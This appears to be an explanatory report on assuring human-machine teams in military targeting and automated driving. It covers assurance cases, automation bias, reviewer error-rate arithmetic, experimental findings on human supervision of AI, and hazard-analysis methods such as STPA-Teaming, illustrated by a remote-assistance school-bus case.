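# Assurance of human-machine teams in military operations and automated driving

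## What does it mean to assure a human-machine team?

Assuring a human-machine team means showing that people and an automated system that depend on each other can do a task safely, and well enough for others to rely on the result. Engineers have long done this for machines alone, such as brakes and flight computers. The need to assure people and machines together has grown as carmakers sell cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises, driverless taxi companies employ remote staff, and armed forces use software to process sensor data before it reaches the officer who decides.

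A car might steer and hold its speed on a motorway while its maker tells the driver to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. Before relying on this arrangement, a regulator would want to know how often the car steers wrongly, and on which roads. It would also want to know whether a driver who has had nothing to do but watch for forty minutes would notice a mistake and take the wheel within the few seconds available.

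In a military example, an officer's screen shows a building that image-recognition software has marked as a possible military target, and the officer accepts or rejects the mark. A commander would need to know the software's error rate, but would also need evidence that the officer has the time and independent information to catch a wrong mark, and that superiors do not punish officers who reject many marks. In both cases, testing the software alone shows only how well the software performs.

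### What makes it a team

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system that depend on each other to do a task. "Human-AI team" and "human-autonomy team" mean much the same, although *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reserves "human-autonomy team" for machines with more independence.

A human-machine team differs from ordinary automation in that the human and the machine depend on each other. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both, using the example of a drone that classifies targets without direct intervention. The operator's orders limit what the drone does, and its classifications change what the operator decides next. An artillery piece has no such loop, because its crew can predict what it will do and it produces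 no information of its own for them to consider. The paper also distinguishes teams from full autonomy, in which nobody intervenes after design and launch.

If the driver's attention depends on how the car has behaved so far, a measurement of the driver holds only for that car, and perhaps only for that version of its software.

### Team member or instrument

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a member of a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it should not count as one. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), he objects that designers cannot deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, so users will be misled and disappointed. He prefers words such as "supertool", which make clear that the machine serves a person who stays in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of ideas about human-AI collaboration, reports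 that he also objects because calling machines teammates blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The National Academies review acknowledges that the AI of its day fell well short of a good teammate, but keeps the term. It judges team membership by function. A soldier's helmet or map improves performance but is not a team member, because it has no interdependent role and no autonomy in carrying one out. Several people who each report separately to a superior officer are not a team either. Armed forces have long worked with animals, so a team member need not be human. The review adds that membership does not imply equal authority or responsibility.

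Others accept that machines could be teammates but deny that most of today's are. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) say that a human-machine team needs a shared understanding of the situation, two-way communication and tasks that pass fluidly between the partners. By that standard, a drone operator with image-recognition software is using a tool. They place Project Maven, the US programme that began with software to flag objects in surveillance footage, between a tool and a collaboration.

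The research literature is no more settled. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 experiments whose researchers had called them human-AI teaming. In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI assisted one person, typically by giving a recommendation before the person made the final decision. Hughes and Habli found it hard to say how the AI in that group was more than a tool. A strict definition, which also requires the human and machine to have distinct roles, would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments.

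Whether software is called a teammate or a tool matters less for assurance than the heat of the dispute suggests. If an officer accepts a wrong mark from the software, the harm is the same under either label. Even the weak sense of "team", mutual dependence, means that assurance has to cover the officer's behaviour. Shneiderman's point about responsibility also holds either way, since somebody has to answer for the result. The type of team that a piece of evidence comes from does matter, and Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one type are unlikely to transfer to another. For example, we can learn little about an officer who accepts or rejects recommendations from an experiment in which a person and an AI share control of a video-game match.

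### Justified confidence

The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that a property stays within stated limits, with stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions, so "the car is safe" is too vague to be one. A claim about the supervised car might be that, over the next year, on dry motorways in daylight, drivers who have completed the maker's instruction will correct at least 99 of every 100 steering errors before the car leaves its lane.

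Evidence is the data relevant to the claim, from tests, simulations, inspections or audits. The argument is the set of reasons why those data support the claim. If the data came from volunteers on a test track who knew that an error was coming, the argument must include reasons why they also hold for a bored commuter. Together, the written claims, evidence and argument form an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the claims concern safety. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) identify the argument as the weak point for AI systems that pursue goals through many steps. They warn that claims and evidence without a sound link between them look like assurance but leave the inference unexamined.

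Several neighbouring words name different acts, and confusion between them causes real trouble. Richard and colleagues separate three of them:

- Testing generates data on how a system behaves under stated conditions.
- Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria.
- The decision to field weighs that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule, and usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation.

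A commander at war may reasonably field a system that tested poorly if the alternative is worse, but nobody should later cite that decision as proof that the system worked.

Certification is a formal statement, by an authority or a body it recognises, that something meets a named standard. Its value depends on how well the standard fits what is being certified. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence technology, points out that existing safety certification frameworks assume deterministic systems (those that give the same output for the same input) and do not account for how AI components fail. People are not deterministic either. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project outline from a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes current methods, including the US military's system safety standard MIL-STD-882E,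 as inadequate for human-machine teams.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system. CRUSER notes that commanders who remain responsible for the outcome will avoid even an advanced capability if they do not trust it. But operators' trust is not evidence that a system is safe, because people trust machines too much as well as too little. One form of excessive trust is automation bias, the tendency to miss what the machine does not flag or to follow it when it is wrong. Experience corrects excessive trust slowly when errors are rare. Suppose a system errs once in 10,000 cases on average, independently each time. About nine in ten operators who handle a thousand cases each will never see it fail. If a second system errs a hundredth as often, nearly all of its operators will see no failure. Most operators of the first system will therefore have the same experience as those of the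 second, and as much reason to feel confident.

It makes more sense to measure performance first and then train people until their trust matches it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive binding on British defence projects, calls for training on a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases that stress the team, so that users can calibrate their trust.

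### Who controls what, and where

A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can intervene. The officer who accepts or rejects each target is in the loop, and the driver of the self-steering car is on it. Both terms describe the person's role but not whether the person can do anything useful in it. Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group, listed what a person needs for meaningful control, and the National Academies repeat the list: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An officer with an approval button, ten seconds and no second source of information is in the loop but fails at least two of these conditions.

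A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. In driving, this is called the "operational design domain" and may cover road type, speed, weather and time of day. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the same term for military AI, and warns against expecting reliability outside the domain or error-free behaviour inside it. For a team, the domain ought to include human conditions too, such as shift length, the number of recommendations per hour and the operator's training. A system can stay within its approved roads and weather while the person supervising it works in conditions far outside those tested.

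SAE International, the engineering body that sets many vehicle standards, divides driving automation into six levels. A level applies to a feature while it is in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
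| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and corrects at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | Need not watch the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and reaches a safe stop unaided | Need not take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Need not take over |

The largest change for the human falls between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver must notice the system's errors without being prompted. At level 3 the critical event is the takeover, when the system passes control to a person, and it is an open question whether someone who was reading a message can drive well a few seconds later. At level 4 the human may be in an office, providing remote assistance. This means advising a driverless vehicle, for instance on whether it may pass a blocked lane, while the vehicle keeps control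 of its own driving. The levels describe only how the work is divided, so a poor level 4 system can be more dangerous than a good level 2 one.

### Component, pair and organisation

Assurance can apply to three things. The first is the component, such as the steering software or the program that marks buildings. The second is the human and the machine doing the task together. The third is the organisation that trains, staffs, supervises and equips them.

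Good evidence about the component does not settle the second object, and simple arithmetic shows why. Two quantities describe a human reviewer. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the machine's errors that the human catches and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the human wrongly rejects. If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, the team's error rate is

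*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If software is wrong in 5 of 100 recommendations, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct outputs reduces the total to about 2 in 100. A reviewer who catches 20% and wrongly rejects 5% raises it to almost 9, which is worse than the software alone. Review reduces errors only if the share of errors caught, *d*, is more than 19 times the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected, *f*. If the software improved to one error in 100, *d* would have to be more than 99 times *f*, so more accurate software is harder for a reviewer to improve on. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is unsuitable for targeting. Striking the wrong building and sparing a lawful target are very different errors, and an evaluation has to report them separately.

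The two rates also shift with workload, with the display, and with what the operator has learned to expect, so a tester cannot measure them once and combine them with any machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), a paper on hazard analysis, treats human and machine as two decision cycles that may run at very different speeds, and identifies a critical class of failures that arise where the cycles interact. The UK Ministry of Defence concludes that teams in which human and AI learn from each other's behaviour need assurance case by case. Two such crews would then need separate evidence even if their software were identical.

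That evidence is hard to get. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and assessed what current methods could establish about AI systems in military command. They did not assess whether operators can supervise such systems, partly because that requires experiments with human subjects, which the practices they reviewed did not include. They did state that an operator's presence alone does not prove oversight. Procurement rules can leave the same gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) analysed the US military's route for buying software and, for a targeting system, found no fixed mechanism to verify that human oversight is technically enabled before a programme moves from planning to execution.

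Even strong results for a human-machine pair hold only while the organisation maintains the conditions that produced them. A trial with rested, well-trained officers is weak evidence of how a night shift at half strength will perform, and the next update may change the software. The UK Ministry of Defence accordingly counts the people who support, train and maintain a system as part of the team. According to its directive, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles when the directive was published. Evidence about an organisation includes training records, staffing, incident reports and its safety management system (the audited processes by which it finds, reduces and monitors risk over a system's life). It must also include how often the system was used, with or without an accident, because an accident rate cannot be calculated from the number of accidents alone.

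The reverse inference also fails. An audit may establish that a taxi company trains its remote staff and investigates every collision, even though the advice those staff give is often wrong. The vocabulary for this third object is also less settled. ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly exclude from their standard the assurance of a service in continuing operation, such as a taxi fleet with remote staff.

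## Why is a good machine with a competent supervisor not always a safe team?

A supervisor who can correct a machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. Whether the supervision helps depends on how often the supervisor does each.

Suppose a machine with an error rate, *e*, of 1% handles 10,000 cases. A reviewer with a detection rate, *d*, of 60% and a false override rate, *f*, of 2% checks every output. Each case then ends in one of four ways.

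| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 40 (team wrong) | 60 (team right) | 100 |
| Machine right | 9,702 (team right) | 198 (team wrong) | 9,900 |

The team errs in 238 cases, or 2.38%, while the machine alone would have erred in 100. The team's error rate is the sum of *e*(1 − *d*), which accounts for the 40 missed errors, and (1 − *e*)*f*, which accounts for the 198 wrong rejections.

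The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that more than half of the rejections must be justified. Here only 60 of 258 are. An organisation that later learns the truth about each case can check this proportion from its own records. Telling the reviewer to be more alert to errors would not be enough, because the 198 wrong rejections would remain even if the reviewer caught every error.

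A review that adds more errors than it removes can still reduce total harm. The reviewer removes 60 errors and adds 198, so the review reduces harm if an accepted error does more than 3.3 times the harm of a wrong rejection. That is easily true if a wrong rejection only means a second look at a photograph. It may be false in a moving car, where a driver who wrongly overrides the steering can cause a crash.

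### Why the two error rates do not multiply

A common calculation multiplies the two error rates and gives a much lower figure. If the reviewer working alone errs in 5% of cases and the machine in 1%, it predicts that both will err together in 0.05%, almost fifty times lower than 2.38%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses this method for a person who is 80% accurate at spotting hazards and an AI that is 60% accurate. It multiplies their miss rates of 20% and 40% to get a joint failure rate of 8%, though it adds that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts.

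Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the team is right whenever either member is right. For spotting hazards, this is nearly true if somebody properly investigates every alarm, but the calculation leaves out the burden of false alarms. The assumption fails when the two give conflicting answers and one person has to choose. On a yes-or-no question, with independent error rates of 5% for the reviewer and 1% for the machine, they will disagree in 5.9% of cases, and the machine will be right in about five of every six disagreements. The team's error rate will be 5% if the reviewer never defers to the machine and 1% if the reviewer always does. To reach the 0.05% obtained by multiplying, the reviewer would have to defer exactly when the machine is right, which amounts to already knowing the answer.

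A supervisor who defers to a machine only some of the time can make the team less accurate than the machine alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which an aid is right 70% of the time, but a user who follows it at their own discretion is right only 55% of the time. If the user's decision to follow the aid is unrelated to whether the aid is right, the team's accuracy is an average of the two members' accuracies, so it falls below that of the better one.

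Multiplying the two error rates also assumes that the errors are independent, and they are not. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people got 37.5% of them wrong, and one of the AI models got 34.7% wrong. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

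People and machines can make the same errors because some questions are hard for both, or because they work from the same data. For example, an officer who checks a building marked by the software against the same blurred image cannot see what the blur hid from the software. Still, in tests by Shi and colleagues, a person was a better second opinion than another machine, because the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two AI models.

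### What makes people miss the machine's errors

If the reviewer in the example judged every case without seeing the machine's answer, and erred in 5% of them independently of the machine, the reviewer would contradict 95% of the machine's errors and 5% of its correct outputs. Seeing the answer first lowers both rates, here to 60% and 2%. This helps the reviewer leave correct outputs alone, but it also means the reviewer misses more of the machine's errors, which is known as automation bias.

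Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide automation bias into errors of omission (missing what the machine does not flag) and errors of commission (following the machine when it is wrong). Their military example of errors of commission is the Patriot missile system.

Shi and colleagues compared people who answered alone with people who had help. In one form of help, an AI offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On questions it got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help. Overall accuracy hardly differed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), so anyone looking only at that figure would have missed the loss of useful corrections. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

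In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance on questions where an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But the gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

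Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people are less likely to detect a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and that they check automation less as it fails less often. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites older work for the related point that automation leaves people with the hardest job, monitoring for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it.

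This means that *d* depends partly on *e*, and a supervisor may perform worse when the machine is better. Suppose engineers halve the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the reviewer, now seeing fewer errors, catches 20% of them instead of 60%. An error gets past the reviewer in 0.4% of cases both before and after the improvement.

Experiments support the direction of this effect, though not those numbers. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters using boxes drawn by a simulated model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall and worked faster, but they became more likely to accept a box around something that was not a target.

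Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 programmers who each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a defect that the checks did not reveal in two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they caught and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so time spent was a much better sign of real checking than confidence was.

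The effect of a visible failure may also fade quickly. Programmers caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The agent also failed in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a car or an air-defence system. Supervisors of reliable machines see far fewer failures to remind them that errors happen.

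A supervisor with a wrong mental model of the machine is more likely to miss its errors, because people look for errors where they expect them. In the letter-search experiment, participants who overestimated the model's accuracy did much worse when it missed a target.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether physicians would notice an AI malfunctioning. The researchers told 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. Each participant then judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's actual accuracy was 90% in the first block and fell to 60%, 50% and zero in the next three.

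In the last block every AI output was wrong, so participants' accuracy equalled their rate of detecting AI errors. That rate was 58%, lower than their accuracy when unaided. Only one in eight participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. Participants' confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI.

Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, a popular remedy for automation bias. This did not help, and in the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block, which made the failure unusual, so this evidence alone is not enough to discard the remedy.

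Workload and time pressure make a person less likely to check the machine. The National Academies warn that decisions made under time pressure, which is common in air force operations, are prone to bias. Constant requests for approval also make people less likely to check. In Military Times, crisis engineer Mikey Dickerson describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that often halted with poorly explained messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times and delivered repeated overdoses.

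### What makes people overrule a machine that is right

The team in the worked example fails because the supervisor rejects correct outputs from the machine. This error is also common in experiments, though automation bias gets most of the attention. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time. By the formula, the physicians must have rejected almost 10% of the AI's correct outputs if they missed all of its errors, and 21% if they caught them all.

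*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports the same tendency in research on diagnostic automation. As a machine becomes more reliable, people rely on it more, but by less than the improvement warrants, so their results fall further short of the best achievable. A mathematical model in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows that neither increasing nor reducing trust always helps, because trusting a weak aid too much can make the team perform worse than the person alone, while trusting a strong aid too little makes it perform worse than the aid alone.

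How much people over-trust or under-trust a machine depends on who they are. The main early evidence from a military task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

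The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also switched more in the harder rounds.

However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it can be the right thing to do. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

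*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, this time separating good advice from bad. The figures below are shares of all the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, so they are not detection or false override rates.

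| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to be misled by wrong advice, but no more likely to accept a correction. They rejected correct advice 229 times and accepted wrong advice 20 times.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, but they still followed wrong advice less often after a statistical adjustment for this.

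The experiment's design matters more for assurance, because it included as many conditions with wrong advice as with right advice. Refusing to change one's mind does little harm when the adviser is wrong half the time, but it would be ruinous if the adviser were wrong only once in a hundred cases. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether the cadets would notice a threat that the software had failed to flag.

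Where overrides are nearly always mistakes, an organisation can forbid them. For example, the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

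### When a person does improve the result

The broadest evidence on whole teams comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*). The paper pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread in the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

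The teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The worked example has the same pattern, since an error rate of 2.38% beats the reviewer's 5% and loses to the machine's 1%. The average conceals a sharp split:

- Where people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46).
- Where the AI alone outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

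Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate both times. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which was better than either alone. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. Even so, the bird team's 10% error rate was about twice the 5% obtained by multiplying the error rates of the people and the AI.

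These results are dated in one respect, because the machines are from before mid-2023. As AI improves, it will outperform the person in more teams, and people have a poor record of supervising machines that outperform them.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reading is too pessimistic. It reports that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust the machine. Teams that received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output tended to do better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (*g* = 0.3, though the range of plausible values includes zero). Teams that received only explanations did worse than the stronger member (*g* = −0.31).

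This is a correlation between studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. The programmers' results fit it. They caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of that gain. Outside the laboratory, feedback may be slow or absent, and an officer who approves a target, for example, may never learn what was in the building.

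Defenders of human supervision also argue, more convincingly, that people add value when they know something the machine does not. The physicians in the heart-sound study had only the recording and a line or two about the patient. A doctor at the bedside could also check the patient's vital signs and appearance. Similarly, an officer may have a patrol's radio report that the image-recognition software never receives.

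The formula shows why such information is valuable. Suppose the officer overrides the software only when a separate report contradicts it, and that such reports expose half of the software's errors and wrongly contradict one correct output in a thousand. If the software alone has an error rate of 1%, the team's error rate is 0.6%. This officer catches fewer errors than the reviewer at the start of the section (50% against 60%), but almost never rejects a correct output.

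People and machines make different mistakes, and combining judgements formed separately can work well. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of only people or only AI systems. But the mixed groups pooled their answers, which differs from having one person approve or reject a machine's output.

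How the machine presents its work also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was better placed when they saw only the search results and evidence, which they could judge for themselves.

Knowing when to listen to the person is harder. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78%. The researchers tested rules for choosing between the two answers across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone.

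An officer with a patrol report may find it easier to decide whether to override the machine, because the report provides a reason to override that does not depend on how confident anyone feels. The 2026 experiments did not vary how much information the person had that the machine lacked, so the size of this advantage remains unmeasured.

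## How is an assurance case for a human-machine team built?

Building an assurance case takes roughly seven steps. Engineers state what the system is for and where it will operate, divide the tasks between people and machine, look for hazards, turn the hazards into claims, attach evidence to the claims, look for reasons the argument could fail, and keep the case up to date. They usually go through the steps more than once, because a hazard found late may force them to shrink the operating domain or move a task from the machine to a person.

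One small example can illustrate all seven steps. A driverless car has stopped near a school bus. It sends pictures to a remote agent, with the question of whether this is a school bus with active signals. The agent answers yes or no, and after a "no" the car may drive past. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described an exchange like this in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The agent wrongly answered "no", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash followed. The numbers below are illustrative.

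### Use, operating domain and tasks

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's definition of remote assistance, which calls it "event-driven" because the advice comes only when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. In the bus example, the agent sees nothing until the car requests help. If the car never requests it, even a perfect agent cannot correct the car, so the case has to cover the car's decision to request help as well as the agent's answer.

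The operating domain might be the streets of one city, in daylight, during term time, with a mobile network that delivers pictures within a second. It might also require trained agents who work shifts of at most four hours and handle one question at a time.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest public account of this kind of work. It has eight stages: operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, failures, operation outside the domain, and verification. It warns against describing the domain too coarsely. If the description of an office robot's domain lists only "doors", it will miss glass doors, which a laser sensor may not detect. Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. For the bus example,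 "school bus" should probably cover small vans with stop arms as well as large yellow buses. SACE has no formula for the right level of detail, but it requires engineers to check that their choice is appropriate and notes that later steps may force them to change it.

Dividing the tasks means deciding who may act on each one and who is responsible for the result. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA review of research on new kinds of aircraft, warn about cases in which one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, and this extra work may be missing from the plan.

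In a simulated day of drone deliveries with 60 flights, one vehicle had a degraded battery. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and monitoring added to everyone's workload. Monitoring is also easy to skip, because a missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing is wrong.

### Hazards between person and machine

In a human-machine team, the exchange between the human and the machine can fail even when both work as designed. Traditional hazard analysis can miss such failures because it is mainly used to find parts that break. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn) treats the human and the machine as two decision cycles and describes a way to find these failures during design.

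The analyst first draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side. Each party observes, orients itself (works out what the observation means), decides and acts. An arrow from one party to the other marks a point where they exchange information. The arrow leads into the receiver's "observe" step, so a faulty message can affect everything the receiver does next.

The analyst then examines each crossing with two sets of questions. One set concerns human intent: does the person use the output as the designer meant, or misuse, abuse or ignore it? The other concerns the machine's behaviour:

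- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable output?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input always give the same output?
- **Stability:** can a small change in the input greatly change the output?
- **Uncertainty:** how does the machine handle doubtful inputs and report its own doubt?
- **Robustness:** does performance fall gradually near the edge of the operating domain, or collapse?

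Next, the analyst rewrites each general failure in terms of the particular system and traces its causes and effects.

Larwood and colleagues try this on a fictional airport, where an AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. A real incident inspired the example. In December 2023, an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the fictional case, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence, then the controller either accepts the AI's recommendation or follows their own plan.

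The analysis finds three possible failures at the point where the controller reads the recommendation. The recommended sequence may keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. Tracing the second failure forwards shows that a controller who repeatedly gets incomprehensible advice may start to ignore the AI, or may accept the advice without understanding it. Tracing it backwards leads to data from the edge of the operating domain and to a scheduler that reacts too strongly to small changes.

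Designers and managers can use the trace to choose remedies. Designers can warn the controller when conditions are near the edge of the system's domain, or test the system somewhat beyond the conditions they expect. They can also add a rule that the sequence changes only when the inputs have changed by a set amount. Managers can watch for controllers who accept or reject suspiciously many recommendations.

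The method needs few resources and can start before anyone has written code, but it includes six questions about the machine's behaviour and only one about the person, which is about intent. Larwood and colleagues leave fatigue, attention and display design to established human-factors methods. They also offer no fixed procedure for the tracing, so its quality depends on the analyst. The method does not estimate how likely a failure is.

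System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), associated with Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts with the accidents to prevent. The analyst names them, diagrams who controls what and with what feedback, and then asks whether each command would be dangerous if it were given, omitted, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon. In the bus example, a "no" is dangerous while the signals are active, and so is a correct "no" that arrives just before they come on.

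Ordinary STPA examines commands largely one by one. Neogi and colleagues describe an extension from MIT, STPA-Teaming, which looks for dangerous combinations of commands from several controllers, including gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The bus example contains a gap, because nobody has decided that passing is safe. The car may treat "no" as permission to pass, while the agent thinks of it as a description of the lights and assumes that the car will make its own check.

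Using both methods makes sense for a remote agent, because Larwood's questions are better at exposing a bad picture or a confusing prompt, and STPA-Teaming is better at exposing confusion over who decides. STPA-Teaming also depends on the analyst drawing the control structure correctly, and it still relies on rules of thumb to uncover new causes of accidents.

SACE adds a useful table that lists, for each decision, the real situation, what the machine registers, and the options open to it. A robot that meets an obstacle can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop, and the table shows which combinations end in a collision. For a human-machine team, the table needs another column for what the person believes. In the worst row for the bus, the signals are active, the agent believes they are not, and the car goes.

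Hawkins and colleagues also list problems that can arise when a machine hands control to a person, including poor monitoring, lost skill, wrong overrides, slow takeovers and doubt about who is in charge. On slow takeovers, they cite a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering.

### From hazards to claims

The claim "Remote assistance is safe" is too vague to test. In a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for turning such a claim into ones that evidence can support or refute. The templates use five kinds of step. An engineer can split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent one, make a vague term precise, calculate or prove a value, or attach evidence. Each step needs a side claim to justify it. If an engineer splits one claim into five, the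 side claim is that the five leave nothing out.

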